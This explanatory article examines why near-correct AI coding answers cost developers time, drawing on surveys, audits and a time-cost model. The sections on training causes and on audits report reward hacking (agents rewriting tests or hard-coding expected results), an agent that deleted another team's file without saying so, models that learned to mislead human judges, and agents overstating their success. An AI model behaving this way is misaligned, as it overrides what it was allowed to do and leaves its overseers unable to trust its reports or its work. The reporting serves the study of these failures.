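# How almost-right AI answers cost developers time

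## What an almost-right AI answer is, and why developers complain about it

AI coding tools write, change or explain computer code in response to requests in ordinary language. They run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text, including code, from very large amounts of it. Programmers adopted these tools quickly. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year, and its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 44% of respondents used AI tools in 2023 and 79% did in 2025.

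Many AI answers are right, and some fail as soon as someone tries them. The complaint developers choose most often is about almost-right answers, meaning code that runs, looks tidy and gives believable results but is still wrong. Such code can take up more time than code that crashes, because someone has to notice that something is wrong before anyone can look for the fault.

A **coding assistant** is a language-model tool that suggests or explains code while a person works. For example, it might complete a half-typed line or explain a pasted error message. A **coding agent** is a language-model system that edits files, runs commands and submits changes with little step-by-step direction. Agents are newer and have spread fast. In 2025, 31% of Stack Overflow's respondents used them. In a smaller survey in April 2026, the figure was 59%, though Stack Overflow notes that daily AI users and people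 in more executive roles drove the later number.

On most professional teams, whoever writes new code, whether a person or an agent, opens a **pull request**, which is a proposed change to the code base that waits for approval before going into the product. In **code review**, someone checks the change and decides whether to accept it. The team usually also runs its **test suite**, which is code that runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with expected ones. For example, a test for a currency converter might enter ten dollars at a fixed exchange rate and check the number of euros that comes out. A test suite covers only the inputs that somebody thought to include.

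### Passing the first checks, failing the requirement

A **near-correct answer** is an AI answer that passes the reader's first checks but does not do what the reader needed. Those checks may be a quick read, one trial run, or the team's whole test suite.

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant for a function, in the language Python, that returns the median of a list of numbers. The median is the middle value once the numbers stand in order. When the list has an even length there is no single middle value, and the median is the mean of the two in the middle. The assistant offers this:

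```python
def median(x):
    return sorted(x)[len(x)//2]
```

Here `sorted(x)` puts the numbers in order and `len(x)` counts them. The double slash divides and rounds down, and the square brackets pick out the number at the resulting position. Python counts positions from zero. Given `[3, 1, 2]`, the function sorts the list to 1, 2, 3, halves the length of 3 and rounds down to get 1, and returns the number at position 1, which is 2, the right answer. Given `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, it halves 4 to get 2 and returns the number at position 2, which is 3, but the right answer is 2.5.

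A programmer who tests the function once, on a list of odd length, sees a correct result and moves on. Even-length lists don't always reveal the fault either. The function returns the correct median for `[1, 2, 2, 5]` because the two middle values are equal. In a list of ten thousand salaries, the two middle values are probably close together, so the error may be too small for anyone to notice in a report. Any wrong result is too high, because the function always takes the higher of the two middle values.

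With one slash removed, the line reads `sorted(x)[len(x)/2]`. Ordinary division in Python gives a decimal number even when the result is whole, and a list position can't be a decimal number. Every call therefore stops with an error message that points to the faulty line. This is an **obvious failure**, a wrong answer that is immediately apparent. The programmer finds the problem within seconds, before any other code depends on the function.

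Whether an answer is "near-correct" depends on the reader's checks and requirements as well as on the code. If a team's test suite includes a list of even length, the original line fails a test immediately, so the error is obvious to that team. The same line is correct for a programmer who wants the "high median", the larger of the two middle values, which statisticians sometimes use and Python's statistics library has a function for.

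### Neighbouring kinds of fault

Several other faults resemble near-correct answers and call for different remedies.

An incomplete answer visibly leaves part of the work undone. For example, the assistant might write a median function that handles only odd-length lists and add a comment that even lengths still need handling, so the programmer knows what remains. Without the comment, the same code would be an almost-right answer, because nothing in it would show that a case is missing.

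Language models also sometimes call library functions that do not exist. An assistant might write `statistics.middle(x)`, although Python's statistics library has no `middle` function. Running the line usually reveals the mistake at once. But Python looks up a function only when the program reaches the line that calls it, so an invented function in code that rarely runs, such as the code that handles a lost network connection, can go unnoticed for months. Such an answer counts as almost right because it passes the first checks.

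Poor style is a separate problem. A forty-line median function with confusing names is unpleasant to read and will annoy whoever has to change it next, but if it returns 2.5 for `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, it does what the programmer needed.

The last related case is correct code for a badly stated request. A programmer asks for "the average", gets the arithmetic mean, and then realises that the report needed the median. The programmer still loses time, but the fault lies in the request, and checking the code against the request more carefully would not have found it. The boundary is not sharp, because if the surrounding files made it clear that the report was about median incomes, a careful colleague would have noticed the mismatch and asked. It is reasonable, then, to define "what the reader needed" as what a competent colleague would have understood from the same request and files. If that colleague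 would also have written the mean, the tool's answer is correct.

### Two hard cases

Some answers solve a different problem from the one the programmer posed. For example, a programmer asks for each customer's median order value, and the code returns a single median for all orders. The code runs, produces a believable number, and may even handle even-length lists correctly. It is still hard to call this answer "near" in the everyday sense, because the programmer will have to restructure the code rather than make a small fix.

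Such an answer still counts as almost right under the definition above if it passes the first checks. "Almost" refers to how close the answer comes to being accepted, not how few edits would fix it. The two can easily differ. For example, the crashing median function is one character away from a version that runs, but nobody would accept it.

A fair objection to this choice is that people often call an answer "almost right" when it needs a small fix, whether or not the need is obvious. A developer who gets a useful draft, spots the missing piece and adds it in two minutes might well call the draft almost right, but it isn't near-correct in the strict sense because it never passed the first checks. The strict sense is more useful for explaining lost time, because a visible gap and a hidden one lead to quite different work. But the looser sense matters when reading surveys, because respondents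 use whichever meaning comes naturally to them.

The other hard case is an answer with an error that an expert would notice but a beginner would miss. Someone who works with statistics every day will look at `len(x)//2` and wonder about even lengths before running anything. A student who has just learned the word "median" will try one list, see the right number and hand the work in. Whether the answer counts as near-correct or as an obvious failure therefore depends on who reads it.

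A function that doesn't meet its requirement is wrong whoever reads it, but some developers will notice the error and others won't, and they lose time when they miss it. Because the definition depends on who is checking, researchers can't count almost-right answers in general. They have to choose the checks first, for instance by counting answers that pass one set of tests and fail a stricter set.

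Expertise is also limited to particular areas, so the same statistician may be a beginner with code that handles network connections or user passwords. Developers seem to use AI mostly where they can judge the result. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those developing with AI use it to generate code in areas they already know, while only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems.

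### What developers told Stack Overflow

The best-known evidence that almost-right answers bother developers comes from Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025). In it, 31,476 people answered the question "When using AI tools, which of the following problems or frustrations have you encountered?" and could select as many answers as they liked. Stack Overflow had not asked about frustrations with AI before, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

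| Answer offered in 2025 | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite | 66% |
| Debugging AI-generated code is more time-consuming | 45.2% |
| I don't use AI tools regularly | 23.5% |
| I've become less confident in my own problem-solving | 20% |
| It's hard to understand how or why the code works | 16.3% |
| Other | 11.6% |
| I haven't encountered any problems | 4% |

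The table on Stack Overflow's 2025 survey page gives 66% for "almost right" AI answers and 45.2% for debugging, but some sources swap the two figures. Stack Overflow's announcement, *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), gives 45% for "almost right" solutions and 66% for developers spending more time on fixes. TechSpot also gives 45% for "almost right" solutions. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* matches the table, and Stack Overflow's press release, *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025), also gives 45% for debugging.

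The 66% is a share of all respondents, including the almost a quarter who ticked the box for not using AI regularly. Without that group, the share who had met "almost right" solutions would be about 56% if everyone in the group had ticked both boxes and about 86% if no one had, a majority in either case.

The link between the two leading complaints is less certain. Stack Overflow says that "almost right" solutions often lead to the extra debugging. That is plausible, but Stack Overflow did not ask respondents whether one problem caused the other. The published totals show only that at least about 11% of respondents chose both. The debugging option also doesn't specify a comparison, so respondents may have been comparing it with debugging their own code, debugging a colleague's, or what they had expected.

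Developers can complain about the time they lose to almost-right answers and still find AI tools useful overall. In the same survey, about 60% of respondents viewed using AI in their work favourably. Among those who answered a question about the effects of AI agents, including coding agents, about 70% agreed that agents had reduced the time they spent on particular tasks.

A year later the survey had 30,903 responses. Antipov (2026), in *Программисты подсели на ИИ, но верить ему по-прежнему боятся*, a Russian news summary of the results, reports that the survey ran from 23 June to 5 August and that 83% of respondents used at least one AI tool. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 14,304 people gave the following answers when asked how much they trust the output of AI tools or agents in their work.

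| Answer offered in 2026 | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure / I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

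The most popular answer, given by nearly half of these developers, was that their trust depends on whether they can easily verify the AI's output. An almost-right answer passes that easy check but is still wrong, so how well the check protects developers depends on what it involves. A thorough test suite takes one command to run and can expose many errors that an equally easy glance at the code would miss.

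Stack Overflow's trust figures for 2025 and 2026 cannot be compared, because the question changed. Stack Overflow adds up the four 2026 answers that express some trust, gets 87%, and calls this a huge increase on 31% the year before. In 2025, respondents rated their trust in the accuracy of AI output on a scale from "highly trust" to "highly distrust", with a neutral option. About 33% chose a trusting answer and 46% a distrusting one. The 2026 answers instead describe the conditions under which someone trusts the output. A developer who generally distrusts AI output but accepts it after checking would have counted as distrusting in 2025 and as trusting in 2026.

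Concern about the accuracy of AI agents may have eased. In 2025, 57% of respondents strongly agreed that they were concerned about the accuracy of information from agents. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 47% did in a smaller survey in spring 2026. More respondents to the later survey used agents themselves, so the drop may reflect better tools, more experience with them, or a different mix of respondents.

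Neither the 2026 overview nor Stack Overflow's post on the results gives a new figure for frustration with "almost right" solutions. The 66% figure reflects the tools of mid-2025, and developers have since moved to stronger models and handed more of the work to agents. It should not be quoted as a measure of what they experience at the end of 2026.

### How far the survey figures reach

All of these numbers come from volunteers. Stack Overflow (2025) says it found respondents mainly through its own site, blog, newsletter and social media posts, and that heavy users of the site were more likely to see the invitation. A Reddit advertising campaign supplied less than 2% of responses. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), which republishes one of the survey's series, warns that the results may not represent all developers worldwide.

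A large sample does not fix this. With more than 30,000 responses, random error is tiny, but if the people who respond differ from those who do not, collecting more responses from the same kinds of people does not remove the difference. It is unclear whether this makes complaints about AI look more or less common than they are. About 35% of respondents in 2025 said that at least some of their visits to Stack Overflow resulted from problems with AI (Stack Overflow, 2025), and a site that people visit for that reason will tend to attract people with that complaint. On the other hand, programmers who rely on AI for everything may no longer visit the site, and some of them may be accepting almost-right answers without noticing the errors, so they would not report a problem.

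Stack Overflow also has a stake in the findings. It bans AI-written answers from its site, and its announcement of the 2025 results presents the company as a "human-verified source of truth" for AI-generated code. This is a reason to prefer the tables to the commentary around them, which has muddled the figures at least once, but not to doubt the tables themselves.

Even with those limits, the 2025 survey supports a modest claim with some confidence. Around 20,800 people picked "almost right, but not quite" from a list of problems with AI tools as one they had met, putting it twenty percentage points ahead of the next most common complaint. A biased sample could shift the exact percentage a good deal, but it would have to be very badly skewed to create a gap that large.

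The survey doesn't measure how often almost-right answers occur or how much time they take. It counted the developers who reported them, so someone who met one such answer in a year ticked the same box as someone who meets several a day.

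## Why language models produce wrong answers that look right

Near-correct answers have several causes, most of which stem from how AI companies train and grade their models. Coding agents may also change the mix of errors that developers see, because they fix the easiest ones before a person looks at the work.

Companies usually train a language model in two stages. In **pretraining**, the model learns patterns in a very large collection of writing and code. **Post-training** then shifts it towards answers that people or automatic checks score highly.

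### Learning from existing text and code

Pretraining favours output that resembles the training data. Most published Python code has matching brackets, sensible names and a familiar layout, so a model learns to reproduce these patterns. Far fewer training examples show how a particular program should handle a list of even length. The model can therefore write a median function that looks like thousands of correct ones but gets that case wrong.

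Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that some errors will remain after pretraining even if the training text contains none. They compare writing an answer with the easier task of looking at a finished answer and judging whether it is valid. Any language model can do the easier task too, if one counts an answer as "valid" whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. The two error rates are then related:

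error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − two corrections

If a model would misjudge 10% of a set of answers that is half right and half wrong, at least about 20% of what it writes will be wrong. This estimate holds when there are many more wrong answers than right ones and the model's probabilities closely match the training text. Real training text contains mistakes, so the true rate may be higher.

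The errors that remain are mostly in details that follow no pattern. Models rarely misspell words, because spelling is regular and examples are everywhere. They get birthdays wrong more often, because nothing about a person's name reveals the date. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already argued that a model that predicts text well should produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions.

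Software has many details like this, such as the name of a rarely used setting or the order of the inputs to an obscure function. A model that lacks the detail can still write code that looks right. But the proof covers models straight after pretraining, and later training can remove some of these errors, for example by teaching a model to admit that it doesn't know.

### Training on human ratings

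**Reinforcement learning from human feedback** (RLHF) is a common form of post-training. People rate or compare a model's answers, a second program learns to predict their ratings, and the model is trained further to give answers that this program scores highly. Raters can only reward what seems correct to them, so they may rate a convincing wrong answer as highly as a right one.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens. In their programming experiment, they trained a small model, DeepSeek-Coder-7B, on difficult problems. They had too few human ratings to train on, so they instead rewarded each program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose this reward because students in a pilot study had mostly judged programs by writing a few simple tests.

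Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model wrote before and after this training. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on any input. Their approval rate was 14.3 percentage points higher for the programs written after training, although those programs were barely more correct. On problems that both versions of the model got wrong, the students approved 29.6% of the earlier programs and 47.9% of the later ones.

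The errors in programs written after training were harder to see. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a student wrote. After training, some wrong programs passed all of a student's three to five tests. They were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. The students put in as much effort as before, averaging 558 seconds per program after training and 540 before. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for correct answers, it became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the weak reward caused the problem.

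A second experiment, on questions about long stories, had similar results, but later work casts doubt on it. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the program scoring the answers had no access to the stories. The model received only a short opening extract, which in 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. They fixed these faults, switched to a newer model and repeated one of the two versions of the experiment. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model showed no sign of learning to mislead.

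They did not repeat the programming experiment or any of the human judging, but they found that the training setup cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of the answers, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. The programming result is still good evidence that a model trained to pass two easy tests can get better at passing easy tests without getting better at programming. It is weak evidence of how large the effect is in commercial models, which are trained very differently.

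*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern outside programming. RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. In a marketplace scenario, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

### Grading that gives no credit for "I don't know"

AI companies compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this rule, guessing raises a model's expected score whenever it has any chance of being right. A guess with a 5% chance of being right, for example, scores 0.05 points on average, compared with zero for "I don't know".

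Kalai and colleagues argue that confident errors survive post-training because benchmarks reward guessing. They imagine two models with the same knowledge, one that indicates when it is uncertain and one that always guesses. The one that guesses scores higher, so a company that optimises for the benchmark will end up with a model closer to that one. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

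Coding benchmarks can also reward guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, among those that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. An agent that writes "the request doesn't say what to do with an empty list" and stops scores zero, while one that picks a behaviour and carries on may score a point. The developer then gets a complete answer that contains a guess. This is an argument about incentives, and Kalai and colleagues did not measure how many coding errors it explains. Models that flag uncertainty are one possible remedy.

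### Training on tests, and stopping when they pass

Programs are easy to score automatically, so companies also train models by having them attempt coding tasks and rewarding the attempts that pass a set of tests. In use, agents often edit code until the tests pass and then stop. If the tests include only lists of odd length, the faulty median function from the first section passes, so a model in training is rewarded as if the function were correct, and an agent stops without fixing it.

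Sometimes an agent passes a task's checks by exploiting them. It might rewrite a failing test, or write code that returns the expected result only for the inputs in the tests. Researchers call this **reward hacking**, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying the task's checks while violating its intent.

In December 2026, the AI security startup Gray Swan launched a public comparison of models that includes a benchmark for reward hacking. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table also includes rates for four other models in the same test, taken from InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

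| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google DeepMind) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

The rates in the table measure cheating, not near-correct code. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. That counts as cheating, though the agent may have written no faulty code. The benchmark also would not count a near-correct function written in good faith. The table does show that the choice of model matters a great deal.

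How often models cheat also depends on the situation. Vaid (2026) tested six leading models in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Severe cases seem much rarer in everyday work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real coding sessions, found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them.

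### Missing project knowledge and vague requests

A model can also go wrong because it lacks a fact that the team knows. Suppose everyone on a team knows that a zero in the company's salary file means "not yet entered". A programmer asks an agent for the median salary but doesn't mention the zeros. The agent writes a function that handles even-length lists correctly but counts the zeros as salaries, so the result is too low. The code would be right for most salary files, and a newcomer to the team could easily make the same mistake.

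Even SWE-bench, a carefully prepared benchmark built from real requests for fixes in public software projects, contains some under-specified requests, according to Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that the people who wrote these requests often settled the details in long exchanges with each other, so the request, the final code and the tests do not always match.

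Only some of these failures are the tool's fault by the competent-colleague standard from the first section. If another file explained the zeros, the agent should have found the explanation. If the explanation existed only in the team's memory, the fault lies in the request, and a better model would help only by asking for it.

### What remains after an agent repairs its own crashes

A coding agent can run its own code, read any error message and try again, so many obvious failures never reach a person. The remaining errors are ones that the simplest checks did not catch. This **filtering effect** can reduce the total number of errors while raising the share that are hard to see.

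The table shows how this could work, using invented numbers for 100 tasks.

| | Without the agent's checks | With the agent's checks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 70 | 90 |
| Obvious failures | 20 | 2 |
| Near-correct answers | 10 | 8 |
| Share of wrong answers that are near-correct | 33% | 80% |

The agent repairs 18 of the 20 obvious failures but only 2 of the 10 near-correct answers. The programmer now receives 10 wrong answers instead of 30, but 8 of the 10 look fine. Code that runs is still more trustworthy than it was without the agent's checks, because the share of running answers that are wrong falls from 12.5% (10 of 80) to about 8% (8 of 98).

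The argument assumes that the agent's repairs produce correct code. The crashing median function from the first section used `len(x)/2`, which triggers a Python error message that a list position must be a whole number. The quickest repair is to add a second slash, which stops the crash but produces the near-correct version. If 3 of the 18 repairs in the example produced near-correct code like this, the programmer would receive 11 near-correct answers, one more than without the agent's checks.

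It also assumes that agents are better at catching crashes than subtle errors. An agent that writes a thorough test suite may catch many of both, and a stronger model may make fewer subtle errors. Whether near-correct answers become more or less common therefore has to be measured, starting with how much of the work that passes its tests is wrong.

### How often test-passing work is wrong

Most of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that human reviewers selected from SWE-bench. An agent receives a project's code and a description of a problem, then submits a patch, a set of changes meant to solve the problem. A patch counts as correct if it passes certain tests from the project.

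Wang and colleagues examined SWE-bench patches from three tools, CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands. SWE-bench runs only the test files that changed along with the original human fix. When the researchers ran all of a project's tests, 7.8% of the patches that had counted as correct failed. They also generated new tests to compare each patch with the human fix, and 29.6% of the patches behaved differently. Because a patch can behave differently and still be correct, they inspected 77 of these by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly incorrect. Overall, they estimated that about 11% of the passing patches were wrong.

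One example concerns SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Under one setting, the library rejected points with ordinary coordinates and gave an error saying the coordinates were imaginary (involving the square root of a negative number). CodeStory's patch turned off the check for imaginary coordinates whenever that setting was in use. The error disappeared and the tests passed, but the library now accepted points that really did have imaginary coordinates. The human fix corrected the check instead.

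Other audits found different rates. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) summarises a 2024 study of GPT-4, in which 31.1% of successful patches were suspicious because the tests were weak. For another 32.7%, the problem description or its comments gave away the solution. Yu, Cao and colleagues (*SWE-ABS*, 2026) wrote stronger tests for patches from the 30 highest-scoring agents on SWE-bench Verified. These tests rejected 19.78% of the patches that had passed, and the top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%. Some of those rejections may be unfair, because tests can require details that the request never mentioned.

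A patch can also work and still be unacceptable to the people who maintain a project. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Nearly all had passed the benchmark's tests.

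The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used this figure to adjust for strict and inconsistent reviewing, and still concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

Not all of those patches were near-correct. Maintainers rejected some because they did not solve the problem or broke other code, and others for poor style. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and revise the work. Half therefore overestimates how often these models' test-passing patches were functionally wrong. The study includes no model newer than Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

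### Wrong statements about working code

Agents' explanations of their work can also be almost right. Leith (2026), in *Between the Commits*, studied a 21,000-line program for which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet wrote all the code, following 678 instructions from a user. Leith split the agent's replies into separate statements and had two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, check a large sample of them against the code and other project records.

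| Type of statement | Accurate, according to Claude Sonnet 5 | Accurate, according to GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| A single checkable fact | 94.3% | 94.4% |
| How existing code works | 91.1% | 89.5% |
| What caused a problem | 89.3% | 90.5% |
| A proposed fix | 79.4% | 79.8% |

The low figure for proposed fixes is misleading because it counts every proposal the user did not adopt as inaccurate. Excluding those proposals and counting as errors only the fixes that turned out to be deficient raises accuracy to 93.4% by Claude's scoring and 92.2% by GPT's.

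Leith also reports that 23.0% or 21.6% of responses, depending on the model doing the scoring, contained at least one inaccurate statement. These figures refer to whole replies, not faulty pieces of code, and leave out proposed fixes. With proposed fixes included, both rise to 29.5%.

Some of the errors would be hard to notice in a quick read. In one reply, the agent said that the program called certain functions "millions of times", although the agent had just measured fewer than 300,000 calls to each. In another, it blamed a missing file on the separation between its workspace and the user's. The file had never existed, because every earlier attempt to create it had failed without warning. A programmer who believed that explanation would have looked for the file in the wrong place.

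A human researcher checked 400 of the verdicts and agreed with 93% to 98% of them, depending on the type of statement, so the scoring seems sound. The main limit is that all the replies come from one project.

### Whether hidden errors are a growing share

Leith's study also shows an agent correcting its own errors before saving changes to the project's history. In 15 of 105 code-writing episodes (14.3%), the test suite caught a genuine error that the agent then fixed. Only four of these errors were in the program itself. Eight were in the tests, and in the other three cases the agent had changed the code correctly but not updated the tests to match.

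METR's counts provide a rough check of the filtering argument's main prediction. Each model attempted the same 95 tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 30, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, released over a year later, passed on 63. Before any adjustment for strict reviewing, maintainers accepted about a third to a half of each model's passing patches.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
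| Patches that failed the tests | 65 | 32 |
| Patches that passed but that maintainers would reject | 15–20 | 32–42 |
| All unacceptable patches | 80–85 | 64–74 |
| Share of unacceptable patches that had passed the tests | 19–24% | 50–57% |

The total fell while the share that the tests missed more than doubled, which fits the argument. But the comparison is between an older model and a newer one, so it does not isolate the effect of agents running their own code. The comparison also counts rejections for style, and maintainers rejected good human patches, which suggests that some of their other rejections were unfair too.

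The reasons maintainers rejected patches also changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced more patches that passed the tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that failed to do their main job. With Claude 4 Opus, more of the problems were only about code quality, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly improved on code quality. The data therefore support an increase from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet in functional errors that tests miss, but not a steady trend across the models.

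METR also estimated that test scores rose about 9.6 percentage points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance rates, widening the gap between them. The estimate is uncertain, and the difference is no longer statistically significant when the comparison includes only models that were the best available at their release.

A direct test would compare the same tasks with and without an agent's own checks, and count both the errors the agent fixed and the errors that remained. Leith's records cover the fixes. Excluding housekeeping, between 10.4% and 13.6% of the later changes were also responses to known problems, but the records can't show how many faults remain undiscovered.

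## Why an almost-right answer can cost more time than a failed one

How much time a developer loses to a wrong answer depends largely on how soon someone notices the error. A near-correct answer takes longer to deal with than an obvious failure, and because it looks correct, the developer has to check the correct answers too.

### The argument step by step

An obvious failure wastes little more than the time it took to ask. Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, watched 14 student and professional developers work on their own projects for an hour each. One of them was building a web dashboard and pasted in code from ChatGPT without reading it. When it failed, he switched to another assistant and kept pasting new versions until one ran without errors, after seven minutes. The error messages ended each failed attempt quickly, but a run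 without errors shows only that nothing crashed, so the last version could still have been wrong.

A nearly correct answer needs more work than a failed one because its bug is harder to find. The median function from the first section returns believable results, so a programmer may not think to test it on a list of even length, which would reveal the bug. If nobody runs that test, the bug may show up weeks later as an odd figure in a report. The programmer then has to work out whether the error is in the data, the report or the function before making a fix that takes a minute.

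**Checking effort** is the time and attention needed to decide whether an answer is correct. **Diagnosis time** is the time needed to find where and why an answer is wrong, once someone knows it is wrong. A crash can also take a long time to diagnose, but the developer learns of it immediately and can start again instead of diagnosing it.

Developers also have to spend time checking correct answers, because an almost-right answer looks the same as a correct one until it is checked. If seven answers in ten are right and the other three only look right, the developer has to check all ten carefully.

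Checking takes a lot of time. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), 21 programmers completed short tasks with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type, and then labelled recordings of their sessions. They spent 22.4% of the time verifying suggestions, more than on any other activity, and 14% writing new functionality.

When programmers put off checking a suggestion, they often had work to do on it later. They edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted without much thought, compared with 18% of those they had verified first. Some of those edits may have been ordinary finishing work, because programmers sometimes accepted a suggestion early to see the rest of it. The study had no comparison group working without Copilot, and it predates coding agents, which produce much larger changes.

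### A simple estimate of the time

Suppose a developer asks an AI tool for a piece of code they could write by hand in an hour. The numbers in this example are hypothetical.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| w | Time to write the code by hand | 60 minutes |
| g | Time to prompt the tool and glance at the answer | 7 minutes |
| v | Time for a careful check | 15 minutes |
| q | Share of answers that are wrong | 0.3 |
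| d | Diagnosis time for a wrong answer | 35 minutes |
| f | Time to fix it after diagnosis | 20 minutes |

Imagine first that all the tool's failures are obvious. The developer uses any answer that survives a glance, and writes the code by hand when the answer fails. The expected time is:

g + qw = 7 + 0.3 × 60 = 25 minutes

Now imagine a tool that is wrong just as often, but whose wrong answers are all near-correct. The developer checks every answer carefully, then diagnoses and fixes the wrong ones. If the check finds every error, the expected time is:

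g + v + q(d + f) = 7 + 15 + 0.3 × (35 + 20) = 38.5 minutes

A tool whose wrong answers are almost right takes 13.5 minutes longer on average than one whose failures are obvious, though both are faster than writing the code by hand. Most of the extra time goes to checking correct answers. A correct answer takes 7 minutes when failures are obvious and 22 when they are not. Since 70% of answers are correct, this 15-minute difference accounts for 10.5 of the 13.5 extra minutes.

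The comparison changes with the developer and the available tests:

| Situation | By hand | All failures obvious | All failures near-correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60 | 25 | 38.5 |
| Expert who could write the code in 30 minutes | 30 | 16 | 38.5 |
| Original developer with good tests (v = 5, d = 5, f = 10) | 60 | 25 | 16.5 |

For the expert, the tool with near-correct answers is slower than working by hand. Discarding each wrong answer after the check, instead of repairing it, would lower the expert's average to 31 minutes. That is still one minute more than writing the code by hand. This assumes that experts take as long as everyone else to check code. If they check faster, the tool may be worth using.

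With good tests, an almost-right answer takes less time than an obvious failure. The tests make errors quick to find, so the developer can repair the answer in 15 minutes instead of writing the code from scratch in 60.

Faster generation matters less. Even if prompting took no time, the original example would still take 31.5 minutes with near-correct answers. Jarmak (2026) argues more generally in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that as code becomes easier to generate, verification takes up a larger share of the work unless it becomes easier too.

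An error rate of 30% may be too high for current tools on routine work. Wang, Pradel and Liu estimated that about 11% of the test-passing patches they audited were wrong. At that rate, with the other values unchanged, near-correct answers take about 28 minutes. A tool with only near-correct failures would have to be wrong no more than about 5% of the time to match the 25 minutes of a tool that fails obviously 30% of the time.

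Real tools produce both kinds of failure, but even a few near-correct answers can be expensive. Suppose only a tenth of the wrong answers are near-correct. Of all answers, 27% then fail at a glance, and the developer checks the remaining 73%, including the 3% that are near-correct:

7 + 0.27 × 60 + 0.73 × 15 + 0.03 × 55 = 35.8 minutes

That is close to the 38.5 minutes for a tool whose failures are all near-correct. The calculation assumes that the developer checks every answer that runs, but checking them all isn't always sensible.

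### When a careful check pays

A developer can also skip the careful check and accept that some errors will get through. Let L be the harm from a missed error, measured in minutes, including the time to find and repair it later and any damage it does in the meantime. Let h be the chance that a careful check finds an error if there is one.

Without a check, errors cost qL on average. With a check, the developer always spends v. Errors that the check finds cost d + f each, and errors that it misses still cost L:

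v + qh(d + f) + q(1 − h)L

The check pays when this total is less than qL, which simplifies to:

v < q·h·(L − d − f)

The right-hand side is the chance of catching an error multiplied by the saving from catching it early. For a 15-minute check, the saving has to exceed these amounts:

| Share of answers that are wrong | Check finds every error (h = 1) | Check finds half of errors (h = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
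| 30% | 50 minutes | 100 minutes |
| 2% | 750 minutes | 1,500 minutes |

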